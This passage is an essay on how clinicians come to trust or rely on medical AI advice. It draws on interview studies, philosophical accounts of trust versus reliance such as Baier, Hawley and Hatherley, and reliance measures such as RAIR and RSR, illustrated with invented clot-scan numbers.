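The Emory clinicians also said they would trust AI less for sicker patients. Three quarters would trust it for a stable patient on a ward, 47% for one who was deteriorating, and 44% for a critically ill patient in intensive care. One would expect this if clinicians want better grounds for trusting advice when they are accountable for more serious outcomes.

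Darla and colleagues took five of the interviewees through a case of septic shock. The five were sceptical of AI for the first fluids and for antibiotics in an uncomplicated case, but more open to it for harder decisions, such as choosing a drug to raise blood pressure. Perhaps they saw little use for AI where a protocol already gave them a good answer, and more where they were less certain of their own judgement. With only five people this is a guess, but it suggests that clinicians' openness to AI depends on how good the alternative is, as well as on the danger to the patient.

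Psychologists at a Danish online clinic drew a similar boundary around risk. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed five of the nine people on the clinic's screening team as they tried a model on four invented patients. The model uses questionnaire answers and background details to predict which of four treatments suits a patient: treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. One invented patient, Jane, had both low mood and a fear of social situations, so either depression or social phobia could have been her main problem.

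The display gave the psychologists an unusually good basis for comparing a measure of confidence with an explanation. The model ran 100 times on each patient, each time with a random 5% of its units switched off, and the screen showed how widely the resulting probabilities spread. A wide spread meant the prediction was uncertain. Below this, one chart listed the answers that supported the predicted treatment and another listed those that counted against it.

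Kelly and colleagues describe trust as developing in stages. The psychologists first made sense of the model, then assessed the risks, then decided to rely on it under certain conditions. They valued seeing the features for and against a prediction because this resembled their own clinical reasoning. But they would use the model only for low-risk work, such as screening before a clinical interview, and only with safeguards such as a flag for suicide risk. Even with a good explanation, they still wanted continuing data on the model's performance.

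The researchers trained the model on the treatments that the clinic's psychologists had chosen for earlier patients, and counted a prediction as correct when it matched the psychologists' choice. For patients who were not in the training data, the model was correct 79% of the time, averaged over the four treatments. A psychologist who disagrees with the model is therefore partly disagreeing with what colleagues tended to do, and those colleagues may have been wrong.

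### Which demands the argument supports

All of this evidence comes from what clinicians said, and much of it concerns prototypes, mock alerts or invented patients, so it shows what they expect to want. Whether they should get what they ask for depends on whether it would help them tell right advice from wrong, or explain their decision honestly afterwards.

Some requests are clearly useful and can be met without explaining how the model works internally. Half of the radiologists wanted to know which patient population the developers had used to train the system. This helps a clinician judge whether the advice applies to a particular patient, just as it helps to know that a drug trial left out people with kidney disease. One participant in the HIV study saw "injection drug use 2022" on the screen and wanted to know when someone had recorded it. If the entry dates from 2020 and the patient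 has since stopped, the clinician has important information that the model lacks.

Other preferences have little to do with whether the advice is likely to be right. All 18 radiologists cared about speed, which is a sensible reason to buy a tool but isn't evidence that its advice is correct. Sixteen said that the institution behind a system affected their trust, and they favoured universities and other non-commercial developers. An institution's reputation is some evidence of quality, but because it is the same for every scan, it doesn't help a radiologist judge which pieces of advice to trust.

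The 11 people interviewed at Emory compared pairs of mock alerts, and eight preferred the alert that did not mention AI. The alerts in each pair also differed in other ways, so they may have preferred it for another reason. Even if they did prefer it because it didn't mention AI, there is still a reason to mention AI. A clinician who doesn't know that advice comes from an AI can't weigh it as AI advice, and will again rely on it without considering the alternative.

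The wish for familiar reasoning is harder to assess. Staff at the HIV clinic looked first for viral load and the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV attacks, and Wu and colleagues recommend that models put such familiar variables at the centre. Two assessments are easier to compare when they use the same terms. But a model that mostly repeats what the viral load already shows will rarely give a clinician new information. One participant said they did not need a risk assessment because they could just look at the viral load. The most valuable disagreements may well come from variables that the clinician would not have considered, but staff found those variables hardest to accept.

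Some HIV staff instead wanted explanations to help them decide what to do next. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from a lack of transport, they would work on that first. This is a reasonable thing to want, but a list of influential features can't fully provide it, because the list only shows what moved the model's prediction. A model may give weight to homelessness because it often occurs alongside other problems, in which case housing the patient might lower the risk much less than the list implies.

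A study's design can also hide why clinicians want an explanation. Hallowell and colleagues criticise a survey that asked physicians whether they would follow a hypothetical risk calculator for pulmonary embolism. Physicians who understood the output were more likely to say yes. But the researchers had deliberately given them little information about the patient, so that they would have no basis for disagreeing with the calculator. The survey therefore excluded cases where a physician's own judgement conflicts with the calculator, which is when clinicians most need an explanation.

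Clinicians are also accountable for their decisions, so they would be entitled to reasons even if explanations did not improve those decisions. A patient who bled after unnecessary treatment can fairly ask why the physician believed the software. The physician could answer that the software is right more often than physicians when they disagree about similar scans, and that the physician looked at the artery again and found nothing on the scan to suggest an exception. That is a better answer than saying the hospital approved the software. The physician could give it without knowing how the software works, but only if someone had collected the accuracy figures for such disagreements.

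## Whether AI can be trusted or only relied on

A physician whose patient bled after unnecessary blood thinners might say "I trusted the software". Many philosophers would answer that the physician only relied on it. They reserve "trust" for an attitude towards people, often called interpersonal trust, and would not apply the word to software however accurate it was. Luhmann's sense of trust requires only a choice and a possible regret, so it can apply to software too.

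### Betrayal and disappointment

*Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) asks how trusting people differs from merely relying on them, and much of the philosophical debate goes back to it. Baier argues that people who trust someone rely on that person's good will towards them. Immanuel Kant had such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he did not keep his hours for their sake. Reliance can also continue after trust is lost. After someone has poisoned food in a shop, customers may have no choice but to keep buying there. They can rely on security guards to deter poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's wish for profit, without trusting anyone.

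Baier also describes trusting as entrusting. One person leaves something they care about with another, who has some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has exceeded that discretion, even if they meant well. But some discretion is nearly always necessary, because people can't foresee everything. A radiologist asked about a clot will mention a tumour they notice at the edge of the scan, but software built only to find clots will not. Good will is therefore useful in cases that nobody planned for.

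The philosopher Katherine Hawley thought that trust differs from reliance because it involves commitment, not because of motives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes a person who regularly brings too much lunch to work and a colleague who comes to rely on the leftovers. The colleague has no grounds for complaint on a day when there are none, because nobody had made a commitment to feed them. Hawley (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, makes the same point about someone who trusts a colleague to remind them of a meeting and is annoyed when no reminder comes. The colleague had no obligation to remind them, so neither trust nor distrust was appropriate.

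The two accounts can differ on whether a person can be trusted. Suppose the radiologist on call has no good will towards anyone that night and answers the phone only because the job requires it. On Hawley's account, the physician can still trust the radiologist because the radiologist has taken on a commitment, whereas on Baier's, the physician can only rely on the radiologist's sense of routine or fear of dismissal.

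Hawley also argues that trustworthiness requires competence. A nice colleague who overestimates their own skill is untrustworthy, and so is one who can't refuse a request and then does the work carelessly. The opposite vice is over-caution, where a person avoids letting anyone down by never committing to anything. A radiologist who ends every report with "clot cannot be excluded" would be an example.

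### Hatherley's argument

In 2020 Joshua Hatherley applied these ideas to medicine, in an argument that Mainz, in *Medical AI* (2024), calls influential. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Trusting someone means more than relying on them. It also means counting on their motives, or holding them to an obligation.
2. An AI system has no motives, and it cannot have obligations or deserve blame.
3. An AI system can therefore be reliable, but it cannot be trustworthy, and nobody can properly trust it.
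4. If AI comes to outperform clinicians at tasks such as diagnosis, clinicians will have to defer to it, and patients will depend on AI where they used to depend on a clinician's judgement.
5. Patients would then have mere reliance where they used to have trust, and the relationship between doctor and patient would lose part of its value.

The first step holds on both Baier's and Hawley's accounts, because software has neither good will nor commitments. The second step fits how people assign blame. If software misses a clot and the patient dies, the family will blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. The condition in the fourth step was a prediction in 2020, but it now seems to hold for at least some written cases, given how far Microsoft's diagnostic system outscored physicians working alone.

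On Hawley's view, trust and distrust both presuppose a commitment, so if software is the wrong kind of thing to trust, it is also the wrong kind of thing to distrust. The participant at the HIV clinic who felt inherently distrustful of AI would then be making the same mistake as a colleague who trusted it, though both could still have well-founded views about how often it is wrong.

### Accounts of trust that include software

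Ferrario and colleagues reject the first step of Hatherley's argument. They hold that trusting a medical AI means relying on it with little monitoring or control of whatever makes it trustworthy. On this view, a physician who acts on the embolism flags and rarely opens the scans trusts the software, even though it has no motives. The account is attractive partly because a researcher could measure such trust by counting how often the physician opens a scan.

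The monitoring account gives odd results in some cases, though. Suppose the physician re-examines the artery, still sees no clot, and treats the patient anyway because the software is usually right. Luhmann would surely call this trust, since the physician has preferred the software to their own eyes, but the monitoring account treats the re-examination as evidence against trust. It also counts a physician who is too tired to look as trusting.

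Ferrario and colleagues partly address the case of the tired physician by separating three forms of trust. Simple trust is a willingness to rely on something without weighing the reasons for doing so. Reflective trust follows an assessment of its reliability. In "paradigmatic" trust, earlier assessments have gone well enough that the person no longer repeats them. The tired physician has only simple trust, while one who compared every flag with the scan for months before checking less has paradigmatic trust. The distinction is useful, but Hatherley could accept all of it, since reliance with little checking is still reliance and Hatherley never denied that people can rely heavily on AI. So far the two sides differ mainly over whether to call such reliance trust.

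Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, challenges this more directly. When a car won't start, its owner is often angry at the car. If the owner had merely predicted that it would probably start, anger would make little sense. Puzzlement would be more fitting, since improbable things sometimes happen. Nickel infers that the owner also felt entitled to count on the car, which is *supposed* to start because that is what it is for. Someone who bets on heads has no such complaint against a coin that lands tails, but may well have one against a vending machine that rejects the coin.

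On this account, someone trusts a device if they are willing to rely on its performance and believe both that the performance is likely enough to be worth relying on and that they are entitled to rely on it. This entitlement is not a legal or moral claim against anybody. Nickel points out that people are annoyed with their own memory when it fails, although nobody had a duty to make it work.

Being angry with a machine may only show that anger is easily misdirected. Nickel allows for this, and aims to show that the attitude exists and makes sense, not that it is legitimate "in the deepest sense". But Hatherley's argument is about what people can properly trust, so someone who accepts it could agree that physicians often feel let down by software but say that they shouldn't.

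Clinical AI also poses a difficulty because, unlike a car, which is supposed to start every time, embolism software is expected to raise some false flags. If the manufacturer publishes a rate of one false flag in ten, a false flag on this patient's scan does not necessarily mean the software has malfunctioned. The physician is entitled to software that errs no more often than the published rate, but this does not guarantee a correct flag on this scan.

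Patients aren't entitled to a correct diagnosis from a doctor either, only to reasonable care, so a doctor who took care and was still wrong has not betrayed them. Software takes no care over a scan, so the equivalent question is whether the people who built, tested and installed it took care.

*Intentional machines* (2022) defends trust in AI against two objections, that people *cannot* trust AI because the idea is confused, and that they *should not* because it is dangerous. Starke and colleagues try to find something like motives in the software itself. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do: from its physical make-up, from what it was designed to do, or by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. They similarly separate three aspects of trustworthiness. Reliability is whether a system works under the specified conditions,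 and competence is how well it performs the task. Intentions concern whether the aims that developers built into the system are compatible with the user's.

The third aspect is the reply to Hatherley, and it has some merit. A developer who fears lawsuits over missed clots and loses nothing from false flags might tune the software to flag very freely. The software would then serve an aim that conflicts with the physician's, and ordinary accuracy figures might not reveal the developer's motive. A hospital should ask about this before buying. But the aim is the developer's, and a physician who found out would sensibly resent the developer, not the program. The defence is therefore stronger as a list of things to check than as proof that software can be an object of interpersonal trust.

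Some more recent work concedes this but keeps the word "trust". *Trust in Medical AI* (2025), on apps for people with diabetes, separates trust between humans from trust between humans and AI. It treats reliance, adherence to ethical principles, and exposure to risk as the core of both. The separation is sensible, but including adherence to ethical principles brings the old problem back. An app can be built to protect its users' privacy, but it does not adhere to a principle the way a person does who was tempted to sell the data and refused. Beger (2025), in the opinion paper *Not someone, but something*, puts the difference more bluntly and compares delegating to AI to "a bet without reciprocity".

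### Whether patients would lose anything

The last two steps of Hatherley's argument, which concern patients, seem weaker than the first three. Physicians already defer to the laboratory about potassium levels, and few people think this has weakened the relationship between doctor and patient. Physicians would have to defer to machines far more than this before patients stopped depending on their doctors.

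The prostate patients Berger and colleagues interviewed did not seem to feel that AI was displacing their doctors. Their trust in AI rested on earlier good care, the staff's expertise and having professionals who were accountable. One man cited a hernia operation, a new knee joint and treatment for a shoulder, none of them related to AI in prostate diagnosis. His trust in the people appears to have extended to their tools. This is roughly the reverse of what Hatherley fears, although these patients had been satisfied with their care and still had professionals responsible for it. Care by AI alone, which Emanuel and Khosla expect to be better for cognitive medical work, would remove the professionals such patients said they trusted, and Hatherley's worry would then apply in full.

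One of Mainz's three objections is that at least one philosophical account of trust between agents implies that medical AI can be trustworthy. This objection succeeds only if that account is correct, but Mainz adds that it would not matter much if it weren't, because people mostly care whether medical AI is reliable. This is hard to deny for a single scan, since most patients with a possible clot would prefer the more accurate reader to the better-intentioned one. But good will can make a person more reliable when something unforeseen turns up, as with the radiologist who mentions the unexpected tumour. This advantage may shrink, because developers can widen what software looks for and test how well the wider version works. It is likely to be smallest for narrow tasks with few surprises.

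The remaining objection is to Hatherley's claim that trust creates moral obligations in the person trusted. Mainz denies that trust does so by itself, and this seems right. Hawley's forgotten meeting is a counterexample, and a physician owes care to an unconscious patient who trusts nobody at the time. But correcting the claim does not show that AI can be trusted, because Hatherley could say instead that interpersonal trust makes sense only towards someone who can have obligations, wherever those obligations come from.

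### Reliance backed by law

Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021), in *Before and beyond trust*, accept the distinction between trust and reliance and conclude that reliance is the better aim. They are writing about the public and the large technology companies entering healthcare. They argue that governments and companies that ask people to trust AI are asking them to accept the risk that the companies will betray that trust, while giving them little reason to believe the companies will not.

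Kerasidou and colleagues' main example is care.data, a 2013 English scheme to reuse patients' primary care records for research and other purposes. People objected to commercial use and feared for their privacy, and the scheme collapsed. Policymakers often cite it as a warning about what can happen when the public loses trust. Kerasidou and colleagues reply that this account leaves out the failure of those in charge to take people's views seriously. They also expect little from voluntary ethics codes, which give people no good reason to trust a company unless they already trust it.

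Reliance, as they describe it, depends on being able to predict what the other party will do. That party keeps to its side of the arrangement out of self-interest, which includes wanting to avoid penalties under enforceable law. Trust may develop later if the arrangement works. Reliance in this sense is close to what Graham, also in 2021, called confidence, so the two proposals make much the same recommendation in different words.

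Kerasidou and colleagues' advice is good for a health ministry, but it works for the physician only if the law holds the developer accountable. Their paper cites legal scholars who found that gaps in English law seemed to protect technology companies and leave clinicians answerable for defects in the AI they chose to use. Under such rules, a physician relies on a product whose maker has little to lose, which is not the reliance that Kerasidou and colleagues recommend.

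The public must also rely on the regulators. In *Cautious optimism* (2025), a study of public views on medical AI, most participants trusted regulators to "do the right thing", but often with conditions. One said regulators often struggle to keep pace with the technology, and would find certification reassuring but still approach it critically. Another wanted an independent central agency, perhaps governmental but wholly separate from the companies. So people still have to depend on someone's honesty and competence under regulation, but depending on several bodies, some of which can punish the others, is better than depending on the developer alone.

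### The people behind the software

If clinicians cannot trust software in the way they trust a person, perhaps they can trust the developer, the hospital or the regulator. Nickel considered this idea in 2011 and rejected it as a full explanation of trust in devices. A driver who turns the key of a Honda relies on the ignition to fire. Honda's employees made the ignition, but they do not fire it, so the driver can't be trusting them to do so.

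In *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, Nickel (2022) instead argues that clinicians who trust an AI application give it discretionary authority over medical questions, much as Baier's trusting person gives discretion to the babysitter. Nickel also sketches a view on which the AI practitioners exercise this authority through the application, to avoid saying that clinicians trust the application itself. The practitioners also take on commitments by inviting clinicians to trust their product.

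The two papers differ, but both can be right about the embolism software if the physician relies on the software to mark the artery and on the developer to have tested it honestly and to report the results. A false flag is a failure of the software, and it can happen even when the developer has been scrupulous. If the developer knew that the software does badly on scans blurred by breathing and left this out of the documentation, the developer has failed too, and only that failure could be a betrayal.

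Whether a *company* can betray anyone is disputed. In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), Hawley doubts that we need to distinguish trustworthiness from reliability for groups. Hawley compares an organisation's statement to a reading from a complex machine. The machine's designers, operators and maintainers are responsible for the accuracy of its readings, although none of them personally vouches for each one. The comparison easily extends to an embolism flag, which is a reading from a complex machine.

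On Hawley's view, people who feel betrayed by an organisation can direct the feeling at the individuals responsible, even without knowing who they are. A homeowner resents whoever wrote graffiti on the front door, but does not resent the wind for blowing litter into the garden. Similarly, the physician can resent whoever left the blurred scans out of the documentation.

Hawley also explains why the distinction between trust and reliance matters more for individuals than for public institutions. We can't require other people to be reliable in every way that suits us, so we need a way to identify what they are obliged to do, whereas we can require public institutions to be reliable in whatever matters to us. The same seems true of medical software, because it has no life of its own that such demands could interfere with.

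In *Trusting groups*, Bennett (2023) replies that groups can be trusted if trust is about commitments. That is plausible for a software company, which signs contracts and publishes claims about its products. Bennett and Hawley could still agree on everything the hospital should demand from the company.

Official approval does not seem to be enough to earn clinicians' trust. By September 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 1,016 AI devices, yet *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* (2025) reports continuing hesitancy about using them routinely, and relates it to the tools' creators as well as the tools. Part of the reason may be that developers, hospitals and regulators can each offer a different kind of assurance. The developer knows the software best but profits from selling it. The hospital can see how it performs on local patients if someone tracks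 the results. The regulator can impose penalties but does not review individual scans.

Nickel describes two kinds of evidence that a user can understand without statistical skill. One is that a failure would bring the designer an effective penalty. The other is that independent parties who share the user's values have staked their reputations on the product. Nickel argues that such evidence matters even when the software is good, because trust without sound reasons is brittle. A physician who relies on the embolism software only because colleagues have had no trouble with it may give it up after one story about a missed clot. Someone who knows that an independent body tests it might first ask whether the software was at fault.

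### What changes for the physician

In deciding whether to treat the patient, the physician needs to know how likely the flag is to be right on this scan, compared with their own reading. The software's lack of good will has no bearing on that.

Hatherley's argument does not rule out trust in Luhmann's sense either, because Luhmann's conditions concern only the person who relies. A physician who could have called the radiologist but followed the software's flag instead, and might regret it, has trusted the software in this sense, even though it has no motives or obligations. Baier and Luhmann are partly describing different things. In *Trust*, a later lecture, Baier notes that trust on Luhmann's view always involves assessing and accepting some risk, which makes "risky trust" redundant. But in her 1986 paper she had allowed for unconscious trust, which Luhmann would have to call confidence.

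Luhmann's account explains why the physician thinks "I should have called", but not whether anyone wronged the physician. If the developer concealed the trouble with blurred scans, the physician has a grievance as well as a regret, and explaining the grievance requires something like Baier's or Hawley's distinction. Luhmann's test also doesn't show whether trust is well placed, since people can choose to rely on a worthless tool and later regret it.

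It also treats following the flag and following the radiologist as the same kind of act, because the physician could regret either. Hawley points out that a person who asserts something takes responsibility for its truth, whereas someone talking in their sleep does not, even if what they say is true. A radiologist who looks at the scan and says "that's a clot" takes responsibility for that claim about this patient. The flag may be just as likely to be right, but no one has looked at this scan and vouched for it, so the physician who acts on it is still the only person responsible for the diagnosis. That is some reason to phone the radiologist even when the software reads scans equally well, though not a strong one if the call would delay urgent treatment.

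## When relying on AI advice is appropriate

Researchers usually call reliance on AI advice appropriate when a person follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. By this definition, a physician who treats a patient because the AI flagged a clot has relied appropriately if the clot is real and over-relied if it is a blur, even if the physician had the same information and reasoned the same way in both cases. This is an odd way to judge a decision, but it lets researchers count how often people rely on advice appropriately.

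Suppose that a clinician and an AI system each say whether there is a clot on 1,000 scans, and that someone later establishes the truth. (The numbers are invented.)

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 720 | 80 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 160 | 40 |

The clinician alone is right on 800 scans (80%) and the AI alone on 880 (88%). They disagree on 240. Someone who always picked the right answer when the two disagreed would be right on 960 scans (96%). Both are wrong on the other 40, so choosing between them can't help, although a further test or a colleague might.

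### Agreement, accuracy and trust

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, eight of which reported how often people agreed with the AI. High agreement does not necessarily reflect reliance, because a clinician who never looked at the AI's answers would still agree with 760 of them. Agreement also rises when people copy the AI's mistakes.

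Sixteen of the studies reported the accuracy of the final decisions, which is more informative but can still mislead. In the example, a clinician who settles every disagreement with the AI by tossing a coin will be right on about 840 scans, and one who always sides with the AI will be right on 880. The second clinician is more accurate but no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that a new feature can raise accuracy just by making people follow the advice more often.

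In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised the score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), so the explanations had not helped them tell right advice from wrong.

Trust ratings have a different problem. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked about 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, first alone and then with AI advice. Participants who rated the AI as more trustworthy were more likely to switch to its right answers, but also more likely to give up a right answer of their own for a wrong one. People can also rely on advice without rating its source highly. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but decides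 that the advice is still the best option. (In Luhmann's sense, that client does trust the adviser.)

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two rates. Both require the person to give an answer before seeing the advice.

**Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = cases where the clinician was first wrong, the AI was right and the clinician switched to the AI's answer ÷ all cases where the clinician was first wrong and the AI was right

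**Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = cases where the clinician was first right, the AI was wrong and the clinician kept their answer ÷ all cases where the clinician was first right and the AI was wrong

In the example, RAIR covers the 160 scans that only the AI gets right, and RSR covers the 80 that only the clinician gets right. A clinician who always chooses the right answer scores 1 on both.

The rates leave out the 760 scans on which the two already agree, because choosing between matching answers changes nothing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that an observer also can't tell from such a scan which of the two the clinician relied on. If both were wrong and the clinician still answers correctly, the clinician must have done something other than choose between them, such as looking at the scan again. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used the two rates in a study of physicians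 in dermatology, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They add that leaving out agreed cases separates how people rely on advice from how often each side was initially right.

Researchers have not settled on these measures. Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used RAIR and RSR or closely related measures, while another ten looked only at whether people's final decisions followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. The simpler method counts the 40 scans that the clinician and the AI both get wrong as over-reliance, although the clinician would have made the same mistakes without the AI. Schemmer and colleagues see an ethical difference between a clinician whom the AI led away from the right answer and one who was wrong from the start.

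### When the choice improves on either alone

If the clinician leaves agreed answers as they are, the number of correct decisions is:

correct = 720 + 160 × RAIR + 80 × RSR

At 0.6 on both rates, the total is 720 + 96 + 48 = 864 right answers. That is more than the clinician gets without the AI, but letting the clinician overrule the AI has led to 16 fewer right answers than the AI gets alone. At 0.7 on both rates, the total is 720 + 112 + 56 = 888, eight more than the AI alone.

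To beat the clinician alone, the total must exceed 800. Subtracting 720 and rearranging gives:

160 × RAIR > 80 × (1 − RSR)

The left side is the number of the clinician's mistakes that the advice corrects, and the right side is the number of right answers that it spoils. To beat the AI alone, the total must exceed 880, which gives:

80 × RSR > 160 × (1 − RAIR)

Here the clinician must catch more of the AI's mistakes than they reject of its correct answers. Schemmer and colleagues state this condition generally, using the actual numbers of cases in place of 80 and 160.

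The second condition is demanding when the AI is the better reader. In the example, a clinician with a RAIR of 0.5 or less cannot beat the AI even by catching every one of its mistakes. If the two rates are equal, they must exceed one third to beat the clinician alone and two thirds to beat the AI alone. (The physicians whom Chanda and colleagues studied scored about 64% on both, though the break-even point depends on the mix of cases.)

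| How the clinician settles the 240 disagreements | RAIR | RSR | Right out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 0 | 1 | 800 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 840 |
| Chooses somewhat better than chance | 0.6 | 0.6 | 864 |
| Follows the AI on a random 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 872 |
| Always follows the AI | 1 | 0 | 880 |
| Chooses better still | 0.7 | 0.7 | 888 |
| Always picks the right answer | 1 | 1 | 960 |

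If a clinician decides at random whether to follow the AI, the two rates add up to 1, however often they follow it. A sum above 1 means they can partly tell good advice from bad. The clinician at 0.6 on both rates has some of this skill but still does worse than one who has none and always follows the AI. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only for results that beat both the person alone and the AI alone. That is a sensible test for a hospital deciding whether clinicians should be able to overrule the AI, but it is harsh on the clinician at 0.6, who has some skill at judging the advice.

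### Knowing which disagreements the AI gets right

The AI is right on 160 of the 240 disagreements, or two thirds. If nothing distinguishes one disagreement from another, the clinician should follow the AI every time, and being free to choose does not improve accuracy. The same is true if the AI's errors are random, because there is no pattern to learn.

Now suppose the patient's breathing blurred 60 of the 240 scans, and the clinician is right on 45 of those. The AI is right on 145 of the other 180. A clinician who overrules the AI only on blurred scans will be right on 720 + 145 + 45 = 910. Using this visible clue gives 30 more right answers than the AI's 880, but the clinician still cannot identify the 50 mistakes that remain among the 240 scans.

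Researchers disagree about what kind of clue a clinician needs. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the advice. If an AI says that a maze has a way out, a person must either solve the maze or take the answer on faith. If the AI also draws the path, the person can check it in seconds. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) replies that usefulness and verifiability coincide only when the explanation directly reveals the truth, and that equating the two ignores how explanations, predictions and features of the case are correlated. The example of the blurred scans supports this reply. Knowing that the patient moved doesn't verify the advice, and a clinician who acts on it will be wrong on a quarter of the blurred scans, but it still improves decisions. Verification is better where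 it is possible, but many scans don't allow it.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, distinguish two kinds of loss. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. The clinician at 0.6 on both rates follows the AI on 128 of the 240 disagreements, rightly on 96 and wrongly on 32. Someone who also followed it 128 times, but only where it was right, would get 720 + 128 + 80 = 928 answers right. The clinician falls 96 short of a perfect 960, losing 32 answers by following the AI too seldom and 64 by following it on the wrong scans.

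Guo and colleagues set their benchmark at the score an ideally rational person could achieve with the information available, rather than at a perfect score. If blurring is the only clue, the benchmark is 910, and appropriate reliance means following the AI on 180 of the 240 disagreements, or 75%.

This avoids a contradiction in the usual way of counting errors. The clinician who follows the AI on a random 90% of disagreements accepts 72 wrong answers and rejects 16 right ones. Most of these errors are over-reliance, which suggests that the clinician should follow the AI less. But if they have no way to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong, following it less will make their results worse, so they should always follow it.

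Guo and colleagues found a similar confusion in their reanalysis of an experiment where people answered questions from the American law-school admission test with AI advice. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow the AI too often, but this hurt their performance only slightly, while following it on the wrong questions hurt much more. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that letting them overrule it would have helped little, even if they had chosen ideally when to do so.

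### When one mistake is worse than the other

Counting right answers treats a missed clot and a needless course of blood thinners as equally bad. To weigh them, let *p* be the chance that the flag is right given everything the physician knows, H_f the harm of needless treatment and H_m the harm of a missed clot. Treating carries an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × H_f, and not treating carries *p* × H_m. Treating is better when *p* × H_m is larger than (1 − *p*) × H_f, which is the same as:

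*p* > H_f / (H_f + H_m)

If a missed clot is nine times as harmful as needless treatment, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. So a physician who thinks the scan is probably clear can still be right to act on the flag. Suppose that *p* is 15%. Treating 100 such patients means 85 needless treatments, or 85 units of harm. Treating none of them means 15 missed clots at nine units each, or 135. (A physician who can order a quick test has a third option, which may beat both.)

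The threshold also means that the physician needs a different level of trust in the software for each of the two possible pieces of advice. The physician should act on "clot" if it has more than a 10% chance of being right, but should withhold treatment because of "no clot" only if that has more than a 90% chance of being right.

Case-by-case grading would record 85 instances of over-reliance among those 100 patients, even though treating all of them was the better policy. Fok and Weld distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the advice turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether following it was a good policy beforehand. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) likewise objects that counts of "incorrect switches" can mislead because they don't account for how little the person could have known at the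 time. Strategy is the fairer basis for judging a physician, but judging the software still requires outcomes, because nobody can estimate *p* without a record of how earlier flags turned out.

Guo and colleagues score decisions by their payoff because some mistakes do more harm than others. If a missed clot does nine times as much harm as a needless treatment, two clinicians who each read 888 of 1,000 scans correctly can cause different amounts of harm. One whose 112 mistakes are all needless treatments causes 112 units of harm, while one who misses 20 clots and treats 92 patients needlessly causes 272.

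The physician also has to combine the flag with their own reading to arrive at *p*, and this is easy to get wrong. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, argue that the value of AI advice is what it adds to the clinician's existing knowledge, not how good it is by itself. Suppose 2% of similar patients have a clot, or odds of 1 to 49. The physician sees a faint shadow that triples the odds to 3 to 49, or about 6%. The software's flag would also triple the odds by itself. If the flag rests on evidence separate from the shadow, the two together give odds of 9 to 49, or about 16%, which is high enough to justify treatment when the 6% from either one alone is not.

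But the software may have flagged the scan because of the same shadow. In that case the flag adds no information, so the chance is still 6%, and a physician who counts the shadow twice will treat a patient who should not be treated. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. In Amin and colleagues' model, clinicians who make this mistake can be worse off with a weak AI that shares much of their evidence than with no AI. RAIR and RSR would not detect the problem here, because the physician and the software both lean towards a clot.

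### Where the measures stop working

All of these calculations require knowing the correct answer, which hospitals often don't establish. If neither the physician nor the software finds a clot on a scan, nobody orders a further test, and a missed clot is discovered only if the patient returns. Sometimes the answer treated as correct is just another clinician's opinion, as it was for the Danish clinic's model.

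RAIR and RSR also require the clinician to give an answer before seeing the AI's advice. Many real decisions do not include this step, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out, because the AI's flag is already on the screen when the physician opens the scan. Asking for a first answer also changes the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that it may reduce over-reliance and that people may cling to their first answer.

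The relevant cases can also be scarce. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, 46 physicians answered 16 questions each, but the physician was initially right and the AI wrong in only 48 of the 736 answers. That is about one case per physician, which is enough for a group average but too few to measure how well any one physician resists bad advice. A physician with no such cases has no RSR, because the formula divides zero by zero.

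The rates don't measure the time and effort that checking takes. A physician who rereads every scan may score well on both and still leave patients waiting. AI advice can also change how much checking a physician does. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a perfectly rational person who receives advice and then decides whether to gather more information. They judge only the final decision and leave out the effort of checking, since the decision-maker often bears it privately. They prove that when there are only two possible truths, such as clot or no clot, advice never makes decisions worse on average, under a broad class of assumptions about how much effort checking takes.

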